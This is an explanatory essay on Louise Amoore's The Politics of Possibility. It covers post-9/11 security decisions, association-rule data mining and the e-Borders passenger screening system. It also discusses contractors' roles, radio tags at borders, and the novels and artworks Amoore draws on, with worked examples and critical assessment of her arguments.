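# Louise Amoore's "The Politics of Possibility: Risk and Security Beyond Probability" (2013)

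## What does the book say changed in security after September 2001?

*The Politics of Possibility* (2013), by Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University in England, is about how governments act on threats whose likelihood nobody can calculate. Amoore argues that before the attacks of September 11, 2001, states mostly dealt with dangers whose frequency they could work out from past cases, and that afterwards they also began to act on dangers they could imagine and infer from data, however improbable. The book has three parts of two chapters each. "Techniques" covers the experts who claim to know about future threats and how they calculate risk. "Spaces" covers borders and the tracking of moving people and goods. "Effects" covers the aesthetics of data and an ethics of what nobody can anticipate. Amoore had published sections of the first chapter in the geography journal *Antipode*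 in 2009 and a version of the second in *Theory, Culture & Society* in 2011.

### Probability and possibility

Motor insurance is a simple case of the older approach. Suppose a company covers 100,000 drivers, and in an ordinary year 5,000 of them make a claim, averaging £2,000 each. The chance of a claim is 5 per cent, so the expected cost per driver is 0.05 × £2,000 = £100, and the company can stay solvent by charging somewhat more than that. It doesn't need to know which drivers will crash. To refine the price, it sorts customers into fairly stable groups. Amoore (2011), in *Data derivatives*, gives profession, salary, neighbourhood and health history as typical categories.

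An official may have to decide whether to guard against a kind of attack that has never happened. With no past cases to count, the official has no probability to multiply by the harm, which may be thousands of lives. The official can wait until there is some record of such attacks, or act because one might happen. Amoore uses the word "possibility" for a future that people can imagine and act on even when its likelihood is tiny or unknown. She thinks governments now approach floods, cyber crime and financial collapse in the same way.

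Amoore states the change most directly on page 58, in a passage that the It's Her Factory blog post *Aesthetics and Horizon in Possibilist/Post-Probabilist Neoliberalisms* reproduces. She writes that risk assessment moves away from "the balance of probability of future threat" and towards "the horizon of actionable decisions". An insurer loses money if its 5 per cent estimate isn't about right, whereas Amoore's official needs grounds for acting today. She writes on page 30 that "guesswork, gut feelings, and instincts" can be used alongside the arithmetic for that purpose.

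The break with probability is less complete than the book's subtitle, *Risk and Security Beyond Probability*, suggests. Amoore calls the first chapter "Probabilities for a World of Possibility", and in the 2009 article behind it she still describes the links that security software finds between people and events as "probabilistic". By 2011 she was insisting that such software doesn't try to predict the future at all. Both descriptions make sense if the mathematics of probability is still used, but now to pick out whom to stop rather than to estimate how often something will happen.

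In her 2009 article *Algorithmic War*, Amoore treats the mining of data on whole populations as one more step in a long effort to make uncertainty calculable. The philosopher Ian Hacking described an earlier step in *The Taming of Chance* (1990). Nineteenth-century states counted births, crimes and suicides and found that events nobody could predict individually occurred at steady rates across the population.

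Insurance works for harms that recur. In 2002, François Ewald, a French scholar of insurance, wrote about the precautionary principle, the rule that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay action against a grave harm. In his account, decision-makers who follow this principle are "to take into account doubtful hypotheses and simple suspicions". Amoore adds that software makes such suspicions look like scientific findings.

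Amoore takes her account of preemption from the social theorist Brian Massumi. Preemption means acting now against a threat that has not formed and may never form. Massumi wrote in 2005 that it makes the consequences of a future event present while remaining "indifferent to its actual occurrence". A government that works this way will find it hard to learn that it was wrong, because a year without an attack could mean either that its officials stopped a plot or that there was no plot.

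Amoore argues that hunches become part of the data. She disagrees with the sociologists Richard Ericson and Aaron Doyle, who argued roughly, in a 2004 study of terrorism insurance, that officials fall back on hunches only where the data run out. Her example is the anti-terrorist hotline that London's Metropolitan Police advertised from 2005 with the slogan "If you suspect it, report it". According to a confidential interview she conducted in November 2006, the operator would ask a caller how many trains the suspicious person had let pass, what they were wearing, and whether they had a bag or were alone, and would build a risk profile from the combination of answers. A single interview is thin support for a claim about how police used the profiles, but it does illustrate the mixing of hunches and data that she describes.

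### Imagination and the dots

Official inquiries into September 11 gave this way of thinking much of its public justification. The first was a joint inquiry by the intelligence committees of the US House and Senate. Amoore quotes its report as finding that "enough relevant data was resident in existing databases" that the authorities could have exposed and stopped the attacks if they had "connected the dots". Computerworld reported that the congressional recommendations included wider use of data mining, the automated search of large sets of records for patterns. Senator Richard Shelby thought "maybe things would have been different" if the agencies had pooled and mined everything they held in one "fusion center".

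The 9/11 Commission, a panel of five Republicans and five Democrats that reported in 2004, concluded that "the most important failure was one of imagination". By this the members meant that leaders had not grasped how grave the threat was. They did not mean that nobody had thought of using an airliner as a weapon. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight—and Hindsight*, the chapter on what went wrong before the attacks, has several examples of people who had:

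- In 1998 Richard Clarke, the White House official responsible for counterterrorism, ran a paper exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives in Atlanta and flew it at Washington. Pentagon officials said they could scramble fighters but had no mechanism for getting rules of engagement from the president.
- Planners at NORAD, the North American air defence command, considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner from overseas crashed into the Pentagon. They dropped the idea as a distraction and too unrealistic.
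- In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration listed a "suicide hijacking operation" among the things al-Qaeda might attempt. They judged it unlikely, because hijackers who died could not bargain for the release of prisoners.

The aviation analysts' paper is probably the best illustration of Amoore's thesis in the record, though it comes from outside her work. The analysts imagined the kind of attack that later happened but judged it improbable because of what hijackers had usually wanted. If Amoore is right, such a low estimate became a much weaker reason for doing nothing after 2001. The 9/11 Commission asked for something close to what she describes when it called for "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

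Planning around an imagined attack was an established Cold War practice, which gives reason to doubt how new the change after 2001 was. The 9/11 Commission noted that since Pearl Harbor, American intelligence agencies had developed methods for forestalling surprise attack. Analysts imagined how an enemy might strike, identified telltale signs, collected intelligence on them and prepared defences. They had applied these methods to the Soviet Union for decades but had mostly failed to apply them to al-Qaeda. Amoore's claim is stronger when it is about how the practice spread after 2001 to the screening of ordinary travellers and payments.

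The case for mining everyone's data was weaker than the talk of "connecting the dots" implied. Many of the missed opportunities that the 9/11 Commission listed concerned particular people whom some part of the government already knew about. The CIA had not put two of the future hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, on a watchlist, and they lived openly in San Diego under their own names. Zacarias Moussaoui was arrested in August 2001 after arousing suspicion at a flight school, but nobody linked his arrest to that summer's warnings. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued against predictive data mining on the grounds that information on key members of the plot was available beforehand, and that the government might have derailed it by pursuing the leads it had.

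"Connecting the dots" can mean following up a known suspect's contacts or searching the records of millions of strangers for a suspicious pattern. The inquiries' evidence supports the first much better than the second, but officials moved from one to the other without distinguishing them. Michael Chertoff, then Secretary of Homeland Security, wrote in 2006 that investigators had used credit card and telephone records after September 11 to identify people linked with the hijackers, and asked whether it wouldn't be better to find such connections before a hijacker boarded a plane. An analyst screening a passenger list, however, usually has no known suspect to start from, as the investigators did with the nineteen hijackers.

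In *Datawars*, Amoore and de Goede (2021) argue that describing September 11 as a failure to use available data made data-led security possible. (Marieke de Goede, a scholar at the University of Amsterdam, had worked with Amoore on the subject since the early 2000s.) If the problem was unused data, the solution was to turn to people who knew how to analyse it, and in 2001 many of them worked for retailers, casinos and their software suppliers.

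### Firms that came to share in the decision

In the first chapter, "On Authority", Amoore argues that consultancies and technology firms gained a part in deciding who counts as a threat. These companies don't formally refuse anyone entry, but by the time a border guard looks at a traveller, software has already combined details such as how the person paid and where they have travelled before, following rules that private contractors helped to write. In 2004 the consultancy Accenture advertised the effect as making the border guard "the last line of defense, not the first".

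The firms also helped define the problem. Amoore recounts that five months after September 11, IBM's federal business manager told a congressional hearing that America's enemies were "hiding in open and available information across a spectrum of databases". On that description, the country needed the kind of product IBM sold. When Amoore wrote the article, the company held software contracts for the American biometric border programme, a biometric trial at Heathrow airport and pilot schemes of the British border system.

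Some of the software was first used in Las Vegas casinos. They used a system called Non-Obvious Relationship Awareness (NORA) to find hidden links among customers, employees and suppliers, and Amoore reports that the Justice Department and federal intelligence agencies adopted it for counterterrorism. A casino can use it to check whether a dealer has an undisclosed tie to a gambler who keeps winning, and an agency can run the same query on a list of airline passengers. Her description of the product relies on information that consultants provided for a 2004 industry white paper, so it is better evidence of the sellers' claims than of the agencies' results.

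People moved between government and business too. Tom Ridge, the first Secretary of Homeland Security, left office in 2005, joined the board of Savi Technology, a maker of radio identification tags, and founded a security consultancy, Ridge Global. By 2006 he was also advising the accountancy firm Deloitte's radio-tag business on government uses. Asa Hutchinson, Ridge's under secretary, set up a homeland security consultancy the same year. These careers show that officials and suppliers shared interests, but not that any firm changed a particular security decision, and Amoore uses them more to open her argument than to prove it.

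Accenture won the contract for US-VISIT, the American programme for checking the biometrics of foreign visitors, after a demonstration described in its corporate history. Its team built a mock land crossing at a site belonging to Raytheon, an arms manufacturer and one of its subcontractors, and attached radio tags to the passports of visiting government officials. The officials' car hit a speed bump and briefly left the ground, but the scanner still read all four tags and put the passengers' pictures on an electronic billboard. In November 2007 Raytheon won the £650 million contract for e-Borders, the British programme to screen passenger data before people entered or left the country. Raytheon led a consortium called Trusted Borders, with Accenture now its subcontractor for information technology. Amoore emphasises that a maker of guided weapons was now supplying the means of picking people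 out at an airport.

The interviews in Amoore's 2011 article are better evidence of whether private staff shared in decisions than corporate histories and sales material, which can't settle the question. In 2009, a designer of border software told her about an "offline team" who "work out the best set of rules", separately from the staff who decide in real time. The designers developed the rules in rapid exchanges, putting questions to immigration, customs, police and counter-terrorism officers. This is good evidence of shared work, though it also shows that many public officials took part.

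### Radio tags, from the warehouse to the border

The radio tag is Amoore's fullest example of a commercial technique at the border. A passive tag has a chip and a coiled antenna but no battery, so it transmits its unique number only when a reader comes near enough to power it. Readers could pick up tags from as far as 25 feet away. A computer then matches the number to a database. For a supermarket loyalty card, the match might bring up past purchases and discount coupons, and for the card of someone who regularly crosses from Mexico into the United States, past journeys, criminal convictions and terrorist watchlists.

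Retailers and manufacturers, including Wal-Mart, Marks & Spencer and Gillette, were tagging individual items so that they could buy from distant suppliers and still track the goods. The Department of Homeland Security then tried the method on travellers. In a trial at five land border crossings, Accenture and Deloitte, working with the chip maker Philips Semiconductors, embedded tags in the paper I-94 forms that foreign visitors carry. Amoore dates the announcement of the trial to August 2004, although her bibliography lists the press release under 2003. A vice president of Philips Semiconductors told a House committee in 2004 that the tags were not very new to the public, who already used such devices in building passes, car anti-theft systems and the Exxon Speedpass for petrol.

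In Amoore's analysis, the tags gave the state a way to keep people moving while still knowing where they were. A government that depends on trade, tourism and migrant labour can't make itself safe by stopping everyone. The political theorist David Campbell had gone further in 1992, arguing that a state that stopped all movement would wither away. Supply-chain managers had faced a similar problem with goods. Amoore finds both uses in Thailand's export processing zones, where firms tracked imported materials with radio labels and their workers' comings and goings with contactless cards.

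Many travellers liked the result. Frequent crossers of the US–Canadian border were promised "the fast lane, where you want to be" with the NEXUS card, and users of the Heathrow scheme were promised a simpler journey. Amoore therefore thinks that surveillance alone is too narrow a description. The same system lets passengers who volunteer for it through faster and exposes others to repeated checks.

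### Why neither "militarised" nor "privatised" fits

Amoore argues that the techniques spread from no single source, military or commercial. Partly because of this history, she rejects both the view that the war on terror militarised civilian society and the view that governments handed security over to business. Radio tags grew out of 1940s research by radio engineers, with roots in military communications, and were adopted by shops and factories before border agencies. The bar code began when a graduate student, Joseph Woodland, drew the dots and dashes of Morse code in the sand on a beach while wondering how a shop till might identify a product. NORA went from casinos to intelligence agencies. Amoore borrows the political theorist William Connolly's word "resonance" for the way practices in different fields strengthen one another without anyone directing them.

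The word "militarised" also draws attention to soldiers and weapons, while Amoore is concerned with software that people rarely see. In lectures of 1976, the French philosopher Michel Foucault reversed Clausewitz's saying that war is the continuation of politics by other means, and treated politics as the continuation of war. Amoore applies this idea to software that divides people into safe and risky, a division she compares to the line between friend and enemy that makes a war possible. The same person can fall on both sides of the line. A migrant worker may count as normal in the economy and abnormal to the immigration authorities, and a British Asian traveller may have the right to visit the United States without a visa and still receive an automated risk score. Amoore still uses some military vocabulary. In her conclusion she allows that these practices are "partially militarizing",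 and she accepts the literary theorist Samuel Weber's phrase "militarization of thinking" for a habit of looking for targets, which she finds in companies, governments and a watchful public.

Amoore objects to the word "privatised" because, she argues, the state has lost no power. The contractors help it act further from its borders and earlier in a journey, and she explicitly denies that governments are outsourcing security decisions to the market. This is harder to accept than the rest, because she also says that decisions are deferred into calculation, and private firms do much of the calculating. Both claims can be true only if officials keep real control of the rules the software applies. Her interviews partly support this, since customs and immigration officers helped set the rules. But a contract as large as e-Borders could also leave a government dependent on a supplier whose system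 its own staff don't fully understand.

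## How does an association rule turn travel records into a border decision?

Officials and contractors wrote the e-Borders rules in the form "if a booking has these features, flag it". Amoore traces that form to a method for analysing shopping baskets. An association rule is a statement that records with some features tend to have another as well, for example that shoppers who buy bread and butter usually buy milk. A computer can find such rules by counting, without anyone knowing why the items go together.

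### From the shopping basket

Rakesh Agrawal was a researcher at IBM's Almaden laboratory in San Jose, California. According to Amoore's 2009 article, Agrawal had lunch with a senior executive of Marks & Spencer in the summer of 1992 and proposed using the retailer's daily sales records to guide its decisions. Kanellos (2004), in *IBM Research and Data Mining*, writes that they met at a customer conference, where the executive raised the problem that the company collected all sorts of data and didn't know what to do with it.

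Bar codes had made it possible to store what each customer bought, where shops had previously kept only total sales for a day or a week. Agrawal, Imielinski and Swami (1993), in *Mining Association Rules between Sets of Items in Large Databases*, described an efficient way to search such records. A manager could ask which purchases go with Diet Coke, or what a shop has to sell alongside sausages to make mustard sales likely. Each rule comes with two numbers:

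- Support is the share of all records that fit the whole rule. If 6 baskets in every 100 contain bread, butter and milk, the support is 6 per cent.
- Confidence is the share of records with the first features that also have the last one. If 8 of those 100 baskets contain bread and butter, and 6 of the 8 also contain milk, the confidence is 6/8, or 75 per cent.

The IBM team tested the method on 46,873 transactions from an unnamed large retailer. The data showed only which of 63 departments each customer had bought from. Of the customers who bought tyres, 98.8 per cent also bought automotive services, and 5.79 per cent of all transactions included both. Reversing a rule can change how often it holds, but its support stays the same. About 80 per cent of customers who bought car accessories also bought automotive services, but only about 72 per cent of those who bought the services also bought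 accessories.

A shop with 1,000 products has 2 to the power of 1,000 possible combinations, too many to count. Agrawal and colleagues therefore had the user set a minimum support. If a pair of items falls below it, every larger combination containing that pair does too, so the program can skip them all. In the test, they set minimums of 1 per cent for support and 50 per cent for confidence, and an IBM workstation found the rules in under three minutes.

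Amoore writes that by 2004 Agrawal's team was leading the export of these techniques to security, and cites a workshop on mathematics and homeland security. According to the National Research Council's *The Mathematical Sciences' Role in Homeland Security* (2004), the organisers wanted to help mathematicians and policymakers understand how the two fields were connected. The workshop does not show that any agency had adopted the method. IBM's contract to run the e-Borders pilot is a more direct link.

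### The same arithmetic at a border

As an invented example, suppose that 1,000,000 passengers enter a country and the authorities would want to question 100 of them, a base rate of 0.01 per cent. A search of the bookings finds that 2,000 passengers paid cash for a one-way ticket on one of a chosen group of routes, and that 40 of them are among those 100.

The support is 40/1,000,000, or 0.004 per cent, and the confidence is 40/2,000, or 2 per cent. A passenger who fits the rule is 200 times as likely to be of interest as one picked at random. But guards who stop everyone who fits the rule will stop 1,960 people wrongly and miss 60 of the 100 they want.

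Now suppose the staff notice that 1,200 of the matches were flying on ski routes and that none was of interest. They rewrite the rule to exclude those routes.

| | First rule | Ski routes excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers flagged | 2,000 | 800 |
| Of interest | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged wrongly | 1,960 | 760 |
| Confidence | 2% | 5% |
| Support | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Of interest but missed | 60 | 60 |

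The new rule is better for skiers and reduces the guards' workload. But it finds no more of the people the authorities are looking for, and it will miss any of them who later take a ski flight.

### How designers meant e-Borders to work

Airlines sent the British authorities two sets of data. One was a short record with the passenger's name, passport number and flight details. The other was the passenger name record (PNR), the airline's booking data, which exists from the time of booking and can hold up to 40 items. Amoore's 2011 article follows the PNR through three stages, mostly as designers and officials described them to her in 2009.

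The offline team of designers and officers first set the rules, discussing what age range to use for "the drug mules route", whether seating patterns mattered when someone held a one-way ticket, and whether a risk score above 50 per cent was useful at a given time of day. An e-Borders official told Amoore about a customs officer who could scan pages of sea journeys and pick out what was normal. It is ordinary, for example, for a contract seaman going home to pay cash for a trip with many legs through seaports, though such a trip looks suspicious. The official said the team was trying to automate "that kind of intuition".

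Software then checked each booking against the rules and produced a score or a flag. Amoore illustrates what a rule might look like with her own examples, which are not copied from the system. In one, past travel to Pakistan, a stay of over three months and a ticket that someone else paid for could together lead to detention. In another, two tickets bought on one credit card for seats that are not together could prompt particular questions.

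At the last stage, a border guard saw a coloured flag, not the argument about the age range. A software consultant explained that the complicated offline analysis had to reach a thousand border staff "in a decisive format". Amoore thinks this matters because the flag hides the hesitations and guesses of the people who wrote the rule and makes the guard's response almost automatic.

The results of each stop went back to the offline team, along with the data of people who were not stopped. A European Commissioner told Amoore that passengers who did not fit the risk level still served a "secondary purpose", as evidence of how normal people travel.

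Some rules had a political origin. IBM was running the pilot, Project Semaphore, when bombers attacked London in July 2005. Tony Blair, then Prime Minister, asked for the pilot to cover flights between Pakistan and London, and Amoore reports that "the British citizen of Pakistani origin" became a new category of interest.

### The data derivative

Amoore calls the flag on the guard's screen a "data derivative". In finance, a derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or a bundle of mortgages. Traders can buy and sell an asset's risk without owning the asset. Similarly, a border guard or a police officer can act on a flag without seeing the bookings behind it. The flag is an inference about who someone might be, drawn from links between items that mean little separately.

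A passenger can correct a misspelt name or a wrong date, but a flag is hard to dispute because the inference can be false even when every item in the booking is true. Amoore asks how a traveller could ever answer, "it is me but that is not why I am here". One designer told her that the analysts worked on anonymous records and could arrange to stop a person before knowing that person's name.

The analogy is weaker where Amoore says derivatives are "indifferent" to what underlies them. The value of an option depends on the share price. An option to buy a share at £10 is worth £2 at expiry if the share then trades at £12. Mortgage derivatives collapsed when enough borrowers stopped paying, though for a while they had seemed unconnected to the underlying loans. Amoore recognises this dependence and says foreclosure rates in 2006 should have been a warning. She sees a parallel in the failed bombing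 of an airliner over Detroit on December 25, 2009. Officials blamed a failure to connect pieces of information, although the suspect's name was already on a watchlist.

Unlike a derivative, a risk flag also has no expiry date on which everyone learns whether it was right. A bad flag mostly harms the traveller, whereas a bad derivative loses money for the institution that holds it. Both differences probably make it easier for an institution to tolerate false flags than bad trades.

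### A norm that moves

Amoore takes her account of what counts as normal from Foucault's lectures of 1977–78, which contrast discipline with what he called security. Under discipline, authorities set a model of correct behaviour and try to make people conform to it, as a school does with its timetable, and they try to prevent unwanted events. Under security, they start from how people already behave and plot "different curves of normality" for different cases. They let people and goods circulate and manage the risks that come with them. Foucault did not think either approach had replaced the other, and e-Borders combined them, since passengers still had to show a valid passport.

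Amoore uses the term "mobile norm" for a standard of normal behaviour that is constantly reset as new data arrive. The deputy director of e-Borders told her that an anomaly would be self-evident only "on this particular day, at this particular time, in this moment". For example, the seaman's ticket, paid for in cash, is normal on one route but odd on another.

Insurers revise their categories too, so part of the difference is just speed and detail. But travellers can't keep to this norm the way drivers keep to a speed limit, because it changes from day to day and only the offline team can see it.

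The ski routes in the worked example come from a real case in Amoore's article. The e-Borders team had a rule that flagged one-way tickets bought by a third party less than five days before travel. The rule produced clusters of false alarms on ski routes because insurance companies book such tickets to bring injured holidaymakers home, so the team added particular flight routes to the rule.

Amoore concludes that false alarms "can never be errors" in the system's own terms, because each one helps to refine the norm. She borrows the historian of science Lorraine Daston's distinction between accuracy (how well a description matches the world) and precision (how sharply it is defined). Amoore thinks the designers cared about precision.

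This explains well why critics who collect stories of false alarms make so little impression on the designers, who can treat every story as useful feedback. But it goes too far as a description of the ski case. The team changed the rule because it was flagging the wrong people, so they cared about accuracy. They also had to find out why it was flagging them, and they found a cause (insurers were paying for the tickets), not just another correlation.

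The team's stops also reveal only some of the invented rule's errors. A guard who questions someone with a broken leg soon learns that the flag was wrong, but nobody questions the 60 people the rule misses.

### Why Amoore doubts that limits on data help

Privacy campaigns usually target what governments collect. After a dispute over European passenger data going to the United States, the two sides cut the PNR fields from 34 to 19. Canada's privacy commissioner ruled that in-flight meal choices were "cultural indicators" and had to be filtered out. Amoore argues that such measures miss the problem, because the flag comes from relations between items and doesn't depend on keeping the items. The UK Border Agency made a similar point in its own defence, saying that it was "throwing the straw away" rather than adding to the haystack.

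In *Security and the claim to privacy*, an essay prompted by the 2013 controversy over the US National Security Agency, Amoore extends the argument to anonymous data. The EU and the United States had agreed to depersonalise passenger records after six months. She says this "scarcely matters", because the rule analysts derived from a journey goes on affecting other people after the traveller's name is removed.

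Amoore's examples are three men suspected of plots or attacks in the United States in 2009 and 2010. Analysis of their travel and financial data had not led authorities to intercept any of them in advance. Afterwards, the pattern of their journeys became the basis for searching for people with British or American passports or visas who had visited South Asia and returned to the United States within a certain period. A student who had visited grandparents in Lahore could fit that description, even if the three men's names were deleted.

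Amoore makes the same point about the 197 leads that Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, generated in 2012 from the American surveillance programme PRISM. Software had done most of the filtering before any named person came to attention, so a rule protecting named individuals would apply too late.

The argument works better against anonymising data than against collecting less of it. If airlines may not pass on the method of payment, the authorities cannot run a rule about cash. In the invented example, say 10,000 passengers hold one-way tickets on the chosen routes and 50 of them are of interest. Without the payment field, the confidence drops from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, and the authorities might well give up on the rule. Analysts can sometimes find a substitute, for instance by guessing a passenger's religion from their name when the meal choice is unavailable. The effect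 of limiting collection therefore depends on which fields are removed. Amoore proposes that critics examine the judgements that go into making a rule, which is compatible with limiting collection.

### Is this really "beyond probability"?

A rule's confidence is a conditional frequency, calculated from past records in the same way that an insurer finds the claim rate among drivers under 25. This suggests an objection to the "Beyond Probability" of the book's subtitle, because the technique that Amoore puts at the centre of the change itself calculates probabilities from the past. The objection is an inference from the 1993 definitions, not a point taken from a published critic.

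It is also poorly suited to rare events. In the invented example, only 100 people in a million are of interest, so no rule that points to them can have a support above 0.01 per cent. The 1 per cent minimum that Agrawal and colleagues used in their test would discard every such rule. Analysts can lower the minimum, but then many coincidences will also pass. A thousand possible booking features make about 166 million combinations of three, and many of those will fit two or three of the hundred people by chance. Any rule for a kind of attack that has never happened has a support of zero.

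A government can also act on a small chance without giving up probability. If each stop costs £50, stopping all 2,000 passengers costs £100,000, or £2,500 for each of the 40 people found. The government could easily think that worthwhile, using the same kind of reasoning as an insurer.

Amoore's later work keeps some of the vocabulary of probability. In *Life Beyond Big Data*, Amoore and Piotukh contrast modern analytics with the "probabilistic calculation" of nineteenth-century statistics. But they also explain that software can join records from different sources "probabilistically" when no shared phone or credit card number connects them, for example by correlating text from Twitter with tagged photographs from Facebook.

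Amoore's best reply is that she is describing how officials justify a decision, whatever arithmetic they use. In *Security and the claim to privacy* she writes that the new kind of inference lets officials act on "even the least probable elements". They choose the features, combine them and decide what a match should lead to, without having to show that an attack is likely. If they count the matches and find that 2 per cent are of interest, they still have to judge whether that is enough to justify a search.

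Amoore (2014), in *Security and the incalculable*, approaches this question through an exchange between Alan Turing and Ludwig Wittgenstein at Wittgenstein's lectures on the foundations of mathematics. Turing insisted that mathematics can be used to make predictions. Wittgenstein answered that mathematics alone makes no predictions and becomes useful only as part of a calculus. Amoore also takes from Turing the idea that mathematical reasoning combines intuition, which suggests a possible answer, with ingenuity in arranging the steps. She concludes that rule-based security decisions are always political, because somebody has to choose how to arrange the steps and that arrangement has effects in the world.

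The e-Borders interviews support this reply fairly well. Blair did not need a minimum support threshold to ask for the Pakistan routes, and the customs officer knew about seamen from experience. However, the reply weakens the link with Agrawal. The IBM method was meant to find rules that nobody had thought of, whereas much of what Amoore's interviewees describe is officers telling programmers what the officers already look for. Her 2011 article gives no support or confidence figure for any e-Borders rule, so we can't tell from it how many rules came from mining the data and how many from the officers.

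## Why does a book about security turn to novels and art?

The customs officer who could pick out a normal journey from pages of sea travel relied on an eye for patterns. Amoore thinks such judgements are partly aesthetic. This is one reason she writes about novels and artworks, since writers and artists have long studied what people notice and overlook. Her other reason is political, as she thinks art can help people see futures that a risk score leaves out. She builds an ethics around such futures in the book's last chapter.

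### Judging the form of data

The fifth chapter, "On Aesthetics", is about how analysts look for a threat that resembles no known case. In passages that It's Her Factory quotes, Amoore writes that the content of the data matters less than "the form of their assembly" (p. 135) and describes analysts looking for something that "feels right" or "looks out of place" (p. 25).

Suppose an analyst sees a chart in which five travellers who booked separately all gave the same phone number. Each booking is ordinary on its own, but together they form an odd pattern. The travellers could be a terrorist cell, or a wedding party whose organiser filled in the forms. Amoore's analyst has no figures for how often such groups turn out to be dangerous, and so judges by how the pattern looks.

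Governments have asked the public to look in the same way. Amoore's *Vigilant Visualities* (2007) describes Highway Watch, a programme that taught American truck drivers what to look for at road accidents. By 2004 the Transportation Security Administration was providing $40 million to extend it to school bus drivers, toll collectors and others, who would now report "suspicious activity".

Amoore explains what such training does in her 2009 article *Lines of Sight*, drawing on the art historian Jonathan Crary. Crary argues that people can attend to one thing only by ignoring most of what surrounds them. He dates a turning point to the mid-nineteenth century, when scientists learned enough about how the body perceives for others to train and manage attention. Employers and advertisers could then try to direct it. Amoore concludes that security screening also involves "screening out". A British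 citizen with family in Pakistan might visit relatives, wire them gifts of money and phone them often. Those habits are ordinary for such a family, but an analyst who sees only the trips, transfers and calls may find them suspicious.

Amoore compares an official's picture of a traveller to a film. A projector shows still frames with darkness between them, and the viewer supplies the movement. Similarly, the official sees a few linked facts about the traveller and imagines the rest of the person.

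### Two maps of London

Amoore opens the article on which her second chapter is based with Thomas Pynchon's novel *Gravity's Rainbow* (1973), in which German V-2 rockets fall on London. The statistician Roger Mexico divides a map of the city into 576 squares and marks the strikes with red circles. His colleague Ned Pointsman asks which squares would be safest. Mexico answers that he can't tell from the map, because each strike is independent of the others and the odds are the same everywhere.

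Mexico's equation is the Poisson distribution, which describes how independent events bunch up by chance. If 576 rockets fell at random on the 576 squares, the expected share of squares with exactly *k* hits would be about e⁻¹/*k*!. About 212 squares would have no hits, another 212 one, 106 two, and 46 three or more. Mexico can predict totals like these quite well, but he can't predict which squares will fall into each group. Amoore calls this kind of knowledge probability.

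An American lieutenant, Tyrone Slothrop, keeps a different map, on which he marks his sexual encounters with paper stars. Rockets later strike each place he has marked. Pointsman thinks Slothrop must be responding to some signal, "something we could be looking at but no one is".

Amoore suggests that the designers of e-Borders were trying to build what Pointsman wanted, a calculation as orderly as Mexico's that could also warn of particular dangers, as Slothrop seems to. But she thinks the finished software is closer to Mexico's map. Once designers have turned a hunch into a rule, a computer applies it step by step, and whatever was open or uncertain in the hunch is lost.

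The comparison fits the designers' ambition better than their software. Mexico's equation works because one strike doesn't help predict the next, whereas a border rule is useful only if past bookings help predict future ones. Slothrop's map also never misses because the novel is written that way, and a designer can't guarantee the same of real software.

Amoore also draws on Jessica, Mexico's lover in Pynchon's novel. Jessica wants to know whether the two of them will live, and she asks why his equation is "only for angels", who look down on all of London. Amoore finds the same gap between the offline team, which sees patterns across many journeys, and the guard and traveller who face each other at a desk.

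Richard Flanagan's novel *The Unknown Terrorist* (2006) takes the side of the person under suspicion. Its heroine, a lapdancer known as the Doll, hides her earnings in her apartment to save for a house. Once she is a suspect, the cash becomes evidence of "a cell financing its activities through drug running and ...". Amoore quotes a conversation in which Tariq, who edits digital images, tells the Doll that he can alter a picture one dot at a time. The Doll later feels that others are altering her in the same way.

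Flanagan's novel shows what it is like to be treated as a suspect, which Amoore's interviews with designers couldn't have shown. But it isn't evidence of how often innocent people are treated this way. Flanagan makes the Doll innocent and lets the reader know it, whereas officials don't know for certain whether a real suspect is innocent.

### What the artists do

The artworks in *Lines of Sight* make routine things look strange. The British artist Michael Landy spent three years on *Break Down*, for which he inventoried everything he owned. In a disused department store on Oxford Street in London, he took the objects apart, and some 7,000 of them passed in pieces along a production line. A visitor could have read the whole inventory and still known rather little about Landy. Amoore compares the dismantling to the way a profile breaks a person into data.

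Rozalinda Borcila, an American artist, filmed airport security for *Geography Lessons* and showed the footage on several screens at once, so that viewers would look again at the searches and the removal of shoes. The Netherlands deported her after she filmed at Schiphol airport. Meghan Trainor, an artist in New York, makes installations in which visitors can play with the kind of radio tags used in shops and passports.

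Amoore sees these works as reversing the logic of the police hotline, which asks people to report whatever departs from the normal. The artists use surprise to make people question what they accept as normal. In *Border theatre*, Amoore and Hall (2010) argue similarly that scanning and identity checks have become so familiar that people barely notice them, and that a surprising encounter with the technology can interrupt the routine.

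This is plausible, but Amoore offers little evidence for it. For Trainor's work, she relies on the artist's account of its purpose, and she doesn't report how visitors responded to any of these works. Someone who enjoyed playing with a radio tag might just as easily have become more comfortable with having one in a passport.

### Possibility and potentiality

The last chapter, "On a Potential Politics", depends on a distinction between possibility and potentiality. Amoore gives a good example of possibility in her 2014 article, although she uses it there for a different purpose. A 2010 manual from the US Department of Homeland Security taught analysts to draw an "event tree". It starts with an attempted attack, which staff fail to stop with probability 0.1. If they fail, security equipment also fails with probability 0.3. That leaves three outcomes:

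- Staff stop the attack: 0.9, or 90 per cent.
- Staff fail but the equipment stops it: 0.1 × 0.7, or 7 per cent.
- Both fail and the attack succeeds: 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 per cent.

Each outcome is a possibility in Amoore's sense because someone has imagined it and given it a branch. An analyst can add more branches, but the tree starts from an attack, so it cannot include a traveller who was never planning one.

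Amoore argues, roughly, that software sets out possible futures so that officials can act on them. Brian Massumi describes digital technology as a way of "arraying alternatives so that they can be sequenced", and he distinguishes this from the virtual, meaning what has not yet become a set of options.

But a life always contains more than any such set, and Amoore calls the excess "potentiality". She draws on the Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben, who holds that a real capacity includes the capacity not to use it, as a poet can write but can also refrain. A score that treats an ability or an inclination as a future act leaves this out. She also draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who wrote about "a life" as distinct from the life of a particular individual. His example is also from a novel, Dickens's *Our Mutual Friend*. When a rogue whom everyone despises is close to death,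 the people tending him respond to something other than his record and care intensely about the spark of life in him. Once he recovers, they go back to disliking him.

Amoore also draws on the philosopher Jacques Derrida, who argues that someone who merely applies a rule has not decided anything, because the rule had already determined the answer. According to Derrida, a decision "must advance towards a future which is not known". On this view, a guard who detains everyone with a red flag has not made a decision, and everyone involved can easily feel that the responsibility lies elsewhere. Amoore concludes that responsible officials have to face what they can't calculate.

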